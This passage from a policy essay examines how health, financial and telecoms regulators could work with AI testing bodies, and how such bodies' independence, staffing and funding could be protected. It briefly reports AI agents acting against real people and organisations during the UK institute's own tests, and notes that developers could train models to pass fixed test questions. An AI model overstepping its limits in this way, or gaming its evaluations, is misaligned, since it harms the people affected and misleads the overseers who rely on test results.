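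A law could deal with the first problem by giving each sector regulator a set amount of testing time a year and the money to pay for it. The regulator could then decide whether drug doses mattered more than advice on chest pain. The other two problems require changing the agreements with developers.

Seconded staff could find the fault even sooner. A pharmacist on loan from the MHRA might try the new version on her first afternoon and notice that it no longer asks about the bottle. She could explain why this matters to the engineers beside her, which is quicker than sending letters between agencies. The Home Office's joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute on criminal misuse shows that a ministry and a testing body can work this closely.

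But if the pharmacist signed an agreement to keep unreleased models secret, she might not be allowed to tell the MHRA about a problem, even though it employs her. Her managers could also move her to work on biological weapons, where her knowledge of chemistry would be useful. Before she starts, the two agencies should agree in writing on what she will work on, what she can report and to whom. Even with such an agreement, one pharmacist can't cover mental health, surgery and pregnancy.

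### Purchasing power and health data

A health ministry may not need any of these rights if the developer wants to sell to it. Suppose England's National Health Service (NHS) buys a version of the chatbot for nurses. The contract could require 30 days' notice of any change and let hospitals keep the old version until pharmacists had checked the new one. If the new one gave the same "10 ml" answer, the hospitals could refuse it. The parent in Leeds, who uses the public version at home, would get no protection unless the contract also covered that version. A developer that earned far more from the public than from the NHS might refuse such a condition.

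Buyers can also build links with testers. The General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's central purchasing, is one of the few bodies that NIST lists as having a memorandum of understanding with the US centre. The list includes no health regulator.

Health data gives ministries another source of influence, and India has set up a testing system that uses it. In February 2026 the Indian health minister launched BODH, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, which the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur built with the National Health Authority. NDTV (2026) reported that BODH would test health AI on anonymised real records before hospitals and health programmes used it widely. The tests would cover accuracy, bias and whether a model works on different groups of patients. The model's developer would not receive the records.

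This gives developers a good reason to cooperate. A company that wants to show its model works for patients in both Delhi and rural Bihar would struggle to collect the data on its own. Sunil Kumar Barnwal, head of the National Health Authority, explained in The Indian Express' *India AI summit 2026* (2026) that under India's digital health scheme, records stay with the hospital, laboratory or pharmacy that made them. Patients must also agree each time their data moves, he said.

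Barnwal also said that India's procurement methods offered no way to determine how to buy an AI tool once somebody had developed it. As long as that is so, developers may not win contracts by scoring well or lose much by scoring badly.

Manindra Agrawal, the director of the Kanpur institute, told The Indian Express that the data loses value once every developer has trained on it, so someone has to keep updating it. Tests lose value in the same way. If a developer trained its model on the paracetamol questions, the model could learn to ask about the bottle in those 200 conversations but still fail to ask about the strength of ibuprofen. BODH would need one set of records for training and a separate set for testing that developers never see.

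### Existing product law

Product law gives a regulator the most power when the product counts as a medical device. If the developer advertised its chatbot as a dose calculator, the MHRA could demand evidence about the update and, if the evidence was poor, act to remove the chatbot from the market. The developer could also have agreed a "predetermined change control plan" with the regulator, covering certain kinds of change in advance. Yap lists these plans among the ways regulators are adapting to AI. A sensible plan for a dose calculator would let the developer shorten the chatbot's answers but not remove the question about the bottle.

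The MHRA would find it harder to act against a developer that presents its chatbot as a general assistant and tells users to consult a doctor. It would have to establish that the chatbot was a medical device before it could deal with the fault, and parents could be using the new version for months while it did so.

The British government accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). At the same time, the MHRA opened a third phase of its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which the regulator and companies try out ways of assessing new products under controlled conditions. This phase concentrates on monitoring AI-enabled devices after they reach the market.

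On 23 November 2026 the MHRA added an Airlock for AI in mental health, in partnership with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. The scheme should help both agencies learn what evidence to request for a therapy chatbot, which would be useful in any later test of a general model. But companies choose whether to apply, and a developer that considers its chatbot a general assistant has little reason to.

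OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health specifically for health, which shows how blurred the boundary has become. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* (Pye, 2026) noted that the product was not yet available in the EU, Switzerland or the UK. Device law could be the reason, but so could privacy law or a business decision.

Parliament could widen the definition of a medical device to include any chatbot that regularly gives people individual medical advice, whatever purpose its developer states. This would cover the paracetamol case, but it would also subject nearly every general chatbot to a full set of duties written for products that do one thing. A narrower law could require only that developers test their chatbots' advice on drug doses and emergencies and send the results to the MHRA. That would fit the evidence better, because the known failures are concentrated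 in a few kinds of question.

### Banks, telecoms and India's draft law

Financial authorities have gone further than health authorities in claiming a say over model releases. On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The board coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. According to the summary of the letter in FSB (2026), Bailey's most immediate concern was cyberattacks, and he called on governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority".

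The FSB can't order a government or a developer to do anything, so Bailey could only ask others to act. The summary mentions no right for financial regulators to see test results or object to a release. But in the letter Bailey treats the release of a model as a matter for bank regulators, and he sent it to ministers who could give their own regulators such a right.

Sarah Breeden, one of his deputies at the Bank, had been more specific about what she needed from testers. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that central banks should cooperate with other official bodies, for example by "drawing on AI security institutes' model testing". She added that models anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, so banks have little time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

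Financial regulators have an easier request to make than health regulators. The testing bodies already measure cyber capabilities, so a central bank mainly needs them to share the results early. The trusted-partner scheme in the June executive order would offer something similar to the organisations it admits. A health regulator needs the testing bodies to ask questions they don't currently ask. Financial supervisors can also make banks repair their systems, but no supervisor can tell parents which chatbot to use.

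India may soon show whether a general law can give sector regulators a larger role. In November 2026, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. A month earlier, NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* quoted officials who listed pre-release vetting and sandbox testing as options.

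Officials at the electronics and IT ministry appear to want sector regulators to write the detailed rules. In the Hindustan Times article *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*, one official said these regulators should go ahead, as the central bank and the securities regulator had done before, because a strict rule from the IT ministry would affect every industry, including those where the risks are small. *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, in the same newspaper, reported in December that the framework would contain broad principles and leave detailed rules to each sector's regulator.

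The telecoms regulator has already started with draft guidelines, released on 30 October, that would make telecom companies accountable for failures of the AI they use, including AI they buy from others, and require them to report serious failures. The regulator doesn't need access to an unreleased model to do this. It puts pressure on the companies it already oversees, which can then demand better evidence from their suppliers.

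A health regulator could treat hospitals in the same way. A hospital that had to answer for its chatbot's mistakes would want to know about the change in paracetamol advice before its nurses did. But this works only where a regulated organisation stands between the model and the patient, so it would not protect parents who ask a chatbot at home.

The Indian officials gave banking, securities, telecoms and cybersecurity as their examples and did not mention health. The health ministry may get a chance to correct that, because officials told NDTV in late November that ministries would see the consultation paper before the public did (*AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*). They were also considering a national AI safety institute. If India creates one, the health ministry could ask for a right to request tests while the institute's rules are still in draft, which would be much easier than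 adding that right later.

### Countries without AI developers

A health regulator in Zambia has no frontier developer it can summon and no national testing body it can join. Yet millions of Zambians may use the same chatbots as people in the UK, perhaps with fewer doctors nearby to correct a mistake.

HealthAI, where Yap works, runs a network for health ministries and regulators that want to work together. HealthAI's *G7 France* names ten member governments: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines, Portugal, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Vietnam and Zambia. Together these countries have nearly 30% of the world's population. HealthAI has asked the G7 countries to join and to support sharing "safety signals", which are early signs that a product may be causing harm.

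In the paracetamol case, a Portuguese regulator that heard of several double doses could warn the other nine members the same day. Each member would then have to check which strengths its own pharmacies sell, because an answer that is safe in Portugal could be dangerous in Zambia. A test in only one country would miss such differences.

Yap also recommends regulatory reliance, in which one regulator uses an assessment made by another regulator it trusts. This would save small agencies a lot of work, but a general chatbot outside device law may have no assessment to rely on.

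HealthAI's description of the network comes from its own appeal for support and gives no example of a developer that changed a product because the members asked. The network has no legal power to require such changes. However, one of its ten members, Britain, has a testing body, so the other nine could ask Britain to test new models on a shared set of medical questions. All ten could also agree on common contract terms. A developer might ignore a demand from Peru for notice of updates, but would find it harder to ignore the same demand from ten governments, including those of India, Brazil and Indonesia.

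### Delay, leaks and thin expertise

Developers could reasonably object that every new participant delays releases. If regulators of health, banking, energy and telecoms each took 30 days, one after another, a release would wait four months. Leading developers now bring out a new model about every two months, so they would have two more ready before the first was cleared. The regulators could work at the same time, which would cut the wait to 30 days. Even that would be too long for a minor update, and some updates fix dangerous mistakes.

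Tests also differ in how long they take. A trial like the one by Bean and colleagues needs hundreds of volunteers and could take weeks or months to organise. A test based on written cases, like the study that collected 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, can run quickly once doctors have written the cases. A regulator could use written cases before release and run trials with volunteers afterwards. This would shorten testing before release, but some faults that appear only in real conversations would reach the public.

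Leaks are a more serious concern in some sectors than others. Each additional agency adds people who know about an unreleased model and its weaknesses. A criminal would pay for a working attack on bank software, and an investor might pay for a launch date. The MHRA could do its job with the answers to 200 questions about medicines, which would be worth little to criminals or investors. A bank regulator needs the results of the cyber tests, so it should meet the same security standards as the testers.

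The objection about expertise also has some force. Few health regulators employ many people who could examine a frontier model, and a small team that received a notice about every update might approve every one without reading the notices. However, a regulator can ask for a test without building it. The testing body has engineers to do that, but it lacks people with medical knowledge, such as the fact that paracetamol syrup comes in two strengths. The study by Bean and colleagues relied on the same kind of knowledge from the seven doctors who wrote the scenarios and listed the conditions.

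Supporters of a formal role can answer all three objections by limiting it to defined triggers. A health regulator might have standing only if:

- the developer advertises the model for health, or adds a feature for it
- the model can connect to people's medical records
- its answers to a fixed set of questions about doses and emergencies change by more than an agreed amount
- doctors or patients have reported serious harm from an earlier version

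If none of these applied, the developer could launch without hearing from the regulator. Otherwise, the regulator would get the relevant results and perhaps ten working days to respond. This would keep most updates out of the process, so a small team could focus on the rest.

The paracetamol update would meet the third condition, but only if somebody ran the fixed questions on it. The testing body could hardly do that for every small change to every chatbot, so developers could run the tests and report the results, with the testing body repeating some at random. Some questions would have to leave out details, and doctors would need to replace the questions regularly so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

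Triggers also cover only the dangers that someone foresaw. Before the first double doses, a committee might have chosen questions about insulin and heart drugs and never thought of children's syrup. A regulator should therefore also be able to request a few tests a year, perhaps five, without showing that any trigger applies.

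## Who controls the testing body

A health regulator's right to request tests would be of little use if an official above the testers could shelve the results. Governments therefore have to decide how much control ministers or a president should have over a testing body.

Suppose testers find that a leading American model can plan an attack on a power grid, a week before the president is due to praise its developer at a public event. If the testers report to the White House, the news could reach someone who can call the developer's chief executive that evening. That person could also ask the testers to soften their wording or delay the report until after the event. Testers who were more independent of politicians could refuse more easily, but their report might go unread.

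People who want the testing body close to ministers worry mainly that nobody will act on its findings. They also value the access to secret intelligence that comes with being part of government. Those who want it further from ministers worry that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass them or a company they favour.

### Four kinds of independence

Specialists in bank supervision have argued about this for decades. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Marc Quintyn and Michael Taylor, distinguished four kinds of independence in *Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability* (2002). Quintyn and Taylor (2004), in *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, explain them for general readers:

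- Regulatory independence is freedom to write technical rules within the law, such as how much capital a bank must hold. An AI testing body would have it if it could choose its own tests and decide what score counts as dangerous.
- Supervisory independence is freedom to inspect firms and act on the results. It is hard to guarantee because most inspection happens out of public view, where interference can be subtle.
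- Institutional independence means a place outside the executive and the legislature. Senior staff need clear rules on appointment and dismissal, ideally involving two separate parts of government. A commission of experts should lead the body, and it should decide openly where commercial confidentiality allows.
- Budgetary independence is freedom from political pressure through the budget.

Quintyn and Taylor's evidence comes from the banking crises of the 1990s. In Indonesia, supervisors were reluctant to act against banks with political connections, especially those linked to President Suharto's family. In South Korea, the finance ministry supervised some lenders itself, and its weak supervision encouraged the risk-taking that helped cause the 1997 crisis. They trace such failures to politicians' incentives. Closing a failing bank makes a government unpopular immediately, but the cost of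 keeping it open comes later and may be much larger. A government deciding whether to delay an AI model faces a similar choice, since the developer and its customers will complain at once, while nobody will notice if the delay prevents an attack.

These cases are suggestive, but each crisis had several causes, and Quintyn and Taylor acknowledge that there were too few independent regulators to test their claims extensively. They also warn that a regulator independent of politicians is at greater risk of being captured by industry. Bank supervisors can revoke a licence, whereas the US and British testing bodies can only report what they find, so their independence matters mostly for what they test and what they can say about it.

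### The US centre's missing director

The US centre shows how quickly a government can change a testing body's leadership. According to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November 2026, the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as director in April and lost him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST, the centre's parent, has since also served as acting director.

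The centre had stopped publishing its safety reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why. In November, two anonymous former officials revealed that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Publication had stopped by August, and in November the Associated Press described the request as recent, so the new reporting line probably didn't cause the halt. The cause may instead be an acting director who has another full-time job and is slow to approve reports, or the confidentiality terms in the centre's agreements with American developers. The critics in the report warned about what the White House might do to findings, but did not claim that it had changed any.

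An informal reporting line is a concern because it leaves few records, so Congress would struggle to find out whether anyone had asked for a change. A power to give the centre written instructions would increase the White House's formal authority, but investigators could ask to see the instructions. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

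A closer relationship with the president could still bring the centre the prominence and money that others hope for. There is some support for this from June 2026, when the centre's work had an unusually direct effect as the White House decided whether Anthropic and OpenAI could release their models widely. But the centre would have to compete for attention. In its statement to the Associated Press, the White House pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

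### How the US and British bodies compare

Neither national body has much independence of the first three kinds.

| Kind of independence | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Commerce secretary changed its mission by announcement in June 2025 | Technology secretary narrowed its remit in February 2025 |
| Supervisory | Cannot demand models or order fixes; officials received a request to report informally to the White House | Cannot demand models or order fixes; White House reportedly asked US developers to delay its access |
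| Institutional | Unit of NIST, whose head is acting director | Unit of the Cabinet Office, which ministers run |

The American institute's mission changed substantially. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, writes that the original institute was supposed to advance the science of AI safety together with academics and civil society. Its successor instead served as the industry's main contact in government. Oduro adds that the focus had already begun to narrow under President Biden. At the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security. Administrations of both parties could make such changes without asking Congress.

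The British institute has been more stable, although its government has also renamed it and moved it to another department. Its staff are civil servants, whom British law generally requires departments to appoint on merit after open competition, so a new minister can't simply replace them with supporters. The institute has also published at least one report that embarrassed it, on the AI agents that acted against real people and organisations during its own tests in July 2026. This is only limited evidence that a body inside a ministerial department can publish bad news, because those affected could have revealed the incident themselves.

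### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

Control can also be too concentrated within one agency. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the executive order of June 2026 gives the NSA's director authority over both the standard for covered models and the decision on which models meet it. It argues that outside experts therefore cannot catch mistakes.

Suppose the NSA's secret benchmark contains 100 simulated cyberattacks, and a model counts as covered if it completes at least 60. A new model completes 68, but a fault in the scoring software marks 15 of them as failures. The model's official score is 53, so it falls outside the scheme, and power companies lose the early access they could have used to repair their systems. NSA staff might find the fault, but they would be checking their own agency's work. A director who wanted to help a particular developer could also exclude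 the model by raising the threshold to 70, and outsiders would see neither threshold.

The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are research organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services.

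Outside assessors would probably catch the scoring fault, but they would offer less protection against political pressure. The centres that the federation names work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so an assessor that contradicted the NSA's director might worry about its next contract. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring assessors to report any disagreement to its intelligence committees, which can read classified reports. Adding assessors would also take time, but the federation considers the delay manageable.

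The director's job is not secure either. Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without giving a public reason. A successor deciding whether a politically connected company's model was covered would probably remember that dismissal.

### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress could try to protect regulators by letting the president dismiss them only for specific failings. The US Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025, Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump instead told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter,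 sued.

On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss those who exercise it. The court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

Roberts reasoned that the FTC is an executive body because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues on behalf of the United States. An AI agency that could block a release would almost certainly have at least one of these powers. Even under Anthropic's cautious framework, where the agency might have to ask a judge for every penalty, it would still choose when to sue, which the court places at the core of executive authority. The plan to put an AI standards body under the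 Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar weakness. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor lists that commission among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

The majority's argument is also the best case in principle for political control. Voters can punish a president whose officials allowed the release of a dangerous model, but they can't vote out a commissioner. Roberts added that officials who are free of the president often end up more subservient to Congress. The argument is stronger for the decision to block a release, which involves weighing risks against benefits, than for a technical finding, such as whether a model can write a working attack on a water plant.

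*Slaughter* leaves three openings for a testing body.

The court did not decide how far executive power extends. It cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. A centre that only tested models and published results might therefore still protect its director. This is far from certain, because Sotomayor's list of doubtful cases also includes a similar body, the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and recommends changes but can't fine anyone.

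Congress may also be able to protect officials below the top level from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court did not directly address "inferior officers", who have limited authority and work under a superior. Older decisions let Congress restrict the dismissal of some of them. A chief scientist who reported to the head of NIST might qualify, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* puts those decisions in question, and possibly the job protections of ordinary civil servants too.

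The last is an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld protection for the Fed's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", as the Congressional Research Service describes it. That tradition goes back to the first national banks, so an AI agency could hardly claim it.

Under these rules, the more power Congress gives a testing body to act on its findings, the less it can protect the people who make them. Congress could soften this trade-off by splitting the work. A testing centre with no enforcement powers would have the best chance of keeping a protected director, and a separate agency under the president's control could decide whether to block a release. The British MPs' plan for a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute is similar, although they proposed it for other reasons.

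According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can also require Senate approval for appointments or stop a commission from acting unless enough members are present. It can require more than a simple majority for important votes, so that the president's party can't act alone. But these rules can also stop an agency from working, which would be risky if an AI law let developers go ahead whenever a review was late, as the American AI Security Act would. A president who wanted a model released could leave seats empty until the deadline passed.

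### Fixed terms and founding statutes

A fixed term would do little to protect the head of a powerful US agency, because the president could dismiss that person before the term ended. But it would make an early departure conspicuous. If a director with a five-year term left after three months, Congress would have an obvious reason to ask why.

A founding statute would better protect the centre's mission. The Trump administration has renamed the centre twice without a vote in Congress. If a law set out its name, purpose and duties, the commerce secretary could not change them by announcement. The president could still choose a director who had little interest in the work.

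Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*, so Parliament can protect the head of a public body from dismissal. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the government's official economic forecasts, is a useful model. A 2011 law created it, and the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. This closely matches Quintyn and Taylor's advice to involve two parts of government.

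However, the law did not require the government to get a forecast before announcing major tax changes, and in September 2022 it announced large tax cuts without asking the office for one. The office's chair kept his job, but the public got no official estimate of the consequences at the time. A 2024 law requires a forecast before major tax and spending measures, and lets the office produce one on its own initiative if the government doesn't ask. An AI testing body whose director had job security would have the same problem if ministers could decide which models it tested.

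The AI Security Institute has no such statute and is not legally separate from the government. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that a planned AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The government has since moved it to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

Other British proposals put more emphasis on powers, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for a statutory right to test models and the MPs' plan for a separate regulator. A right to test would make the government's testing institute less dependent on companies, but it would not protect staff from a minister who disliked the results. A good statute would need to provide both the right to test and protection for staff.

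Even if a statute protects the testing body, a British government with a majority in the House of Commons could change the law fairly easily. Quintyn and Taylor make a related point about central banks, whose independence is fragile where politicians can withdraw it without much consequence for themselves. In Britain, a statute would mainly force ministers to make changes in public and defend them in Parliament. In the United States, a statute is harder to repeal because both chambers and the president normally have to agree, but it can't do much to keep a director in office.

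### Staff who move to and from developers

Testers who are protected from ministers can still favour companies they used to work for or hope to join. People often move between AI companies and testing bodies because few have the necessary skills. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that either acted improperly, and a testing body that refused to hire such people would be much worse at its job.

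General ethics rules already cover some conflicts of interest. US officials must stay out of decisions that would affect their own shareholdings, and they can't work on a matter involving a company while negotiating a job with it. After they leave, they can never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they worked on personally. In Britain, senior civil servants need approval for outside jobs for two years after leaving.

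These rules leave a gap for testers. Suppose an engineer in the US centre spends March looking for ways around a developer's safeguards, begins job talks with that developer in May, and joins it in July. If she stays away from its models once the talks start and never contacts her old colleagues on its behalf, she may break no rule. But she knew in March that the developer was a likely employer, and she now knows which of its safeguards the government never managed to test.

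A testing body could require staff to sell their shares in developers before they start and bar them from working on their former employer's models for a year. It could also pay testers to wait six months before joining any developer whose models they had recently examined. A longer wait would protect the body better but would deter good applicants, since anyone away from frontier research for two years would fall far behind. Dismissing a director because he once worked for a developer, as in Burns's case, is a much cruder rule. It prevents him from favouring that developer, but it also allows a government to remove experts who came from companies it dislikes and keep those who came from companies it likes.

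The same problem affects evaluators who are not government employees. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer should neither pay nor manage such evaluators, even when they work in its building.

### Comparing what testers find with what they publish

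The best evidence of who controls a testing body would be a record of what happens to its unwelcome findings. Testers could write a dated summary of each result before any minister, White House official or developer saw the result, and send a sealed copy to a public auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States or the National Audit Office in Britain. A year later, the auditor would compare the summaries with the published reports and state how many findings were missing or milder, without revealing dangerous details.

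Some changes would be improvements, because a developer may point out a real mistake. Testers should therefore record who asked for each change and why. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest counting how many decisions inside AI companies change after someone challenges them.

The British institute and the US centre often test the same developers' models, so they can be compared fairly directly. If each found 20 serious weaknesses in American models, but the British institute published 15 and the US centre published three, the difference could be due to political control or to confidentiality terms. The US centre has also published assessments of Chinese models that anyone can download, which it can test without an agreement with the developer. A fair comparison would therefore leave out findings that a contract kept secret, and would look separately at weaknesses that developers had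 already fixed, since publishing those does little harm.

Changes within one country would be even more informative. If the White House formalised its reporting line with the centre, the auditor could compare the share of unwelcome findings published in the year before and the year after. A sharp fall would support the critics, especially if most of the unpublished findings concerned companies on good terms with the president. If the share held steady and officials acted on the findings sooner, those who want the centre closer to the White House would have the better argument.

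## Who pays for testing

A director with a secure job and a clear legal mission can still lose half her staff to a budget cut. Quintyn and Taylor counted freedom from budget pressure as the fourth kind of independence, and it depends on where the money comes from.

When testers find a serious weakness in a new model, the developer may delay its launch. The delay is expensive, so the developer's managers may want more lenient testers next time. How they could use money to get them depends on how the testing is funded.

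| Arrangement | Who controls the money | How someone could use it to influence a result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual public budget | Legislature and ministers | Politicians cut next year's budget, perhaps after the developer lobbies them |
| Levy | Whoever sets the formula and the total | A developer that pays a large share threatens to leave, or lobbies for a lower total |
| Fee per review | Developers, through the number of models they submit | Developers submit fewer models, or take them to another reviewer |
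| Payment to an evaluator the company chooses | The company under test | The company hires someone more lenient next time |
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | The fund's administrator | The administrator steers work to lenient evaluators, or a large contributor withholds payment |

Companies pay under both a levy and a fee per review, but the two give the testing body different incentives. A body that charged $2 million per review would need 40 reviews a year to raise $80 million. If developers called half their updates too minor to submit, it would lose half its income. Under a levy, its income would stay the same however many models it tested, so it could insist on seeing the updates without appearing to seek more fees.

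Drug companies have paid fees for US drug reviews since 1992, in return for review deadlines that later caused problems. They can't take an application to a rival US regulator, but an AI developer might be able to.

### What the US and British bodies receive

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The official statement accompanying the 2026 spending law makes that figure a maximum, allowing the centre "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

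Estimates of the British AI Security Institute's funding come from press reports, which disagree. If the American centre (CAISI) receives an eighth as much as the institute, the institute receives about $80 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, or a little under $60 million. The reports may use different years or exchange rates. Until there is an official British figure, it is safer to say that the institute receives six to eight times as much as the centre than to say eight times.

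The American budget is small for the work. If an engineer cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 engineers and leave nothing for computing power. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in private companies.

The difference in resources may already affect what the testers find. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. The British institute has more money and three times the staff, which could explain this, but the developers may also have left out American findings to keep them confidential.

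Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. He thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right figure.

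An annual public budget leaves the centre vulnerable to pressure over its findings. A committee that disliked them could hold its funding at $10 million for another year and blame the deficit. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which is welcome, but a developer could also lobby for less after a bad result.

To give its institute more certainty, Britain promised in the institute's founding paper to keep funding at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. A later government can break that promise, but it would at least have to explain why.

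### Credit ratings before 2008

A tested company has the most influence when it hires its own auditors, as the signatories of the White House Accord do. Credit-rating agencies worked in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis.

Banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how likely investors were to get their money back. An agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. If an analyst insisted on a lower rating, the bank could take the securities to a competitor and the agency could lose the job. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

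Some of this was honest error. The agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an agency with no commercial pressure might have made the same mistake. Better evidence on whether payment affects ratings comes from a study by Strobl and Xia, cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

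Reformers tried to weaken the link between credit rating agencies' fees and their ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies under which banks had to pay upfront, so an agency no longer lost its whole fee by being strict. The bank could still choose another agency next time. Two years later the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some securities, but the final law required a study instead, and the SEC did not adopt the system.

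AI companies are now hiring evaluators on similar terms. In September 2026 Anthropic formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not also sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. US law restricts financial auditors in this way, because an auditor with a lucrative consulting contract could lose it by signing an unfavorable report.

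### The Gujarat experiment

Assigning evaluators has been tested experimentally, though for factory pollution rather than AI. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories had been required to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each factory chose and paid.

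Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while taking and analysing the samples for a typical plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

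- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

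Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For particulates, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, while only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

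Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut the rate of false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems in the same year also reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Auditors under the new system still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

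About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

However, better incentives for auditors did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted an audit. In the first year, 70% of plants submitted one under the new system and 74% under the old one. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Better incentives for AI evaluators likewise wouldn't help if a developer refused to be tested.

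### What a testing body could copy

All four parts have a plausible equivalent for AI.

| Part | Equivalent for AI models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Draw from evaluators with the right skills and no conflict of interest | Few evaluators qualify |
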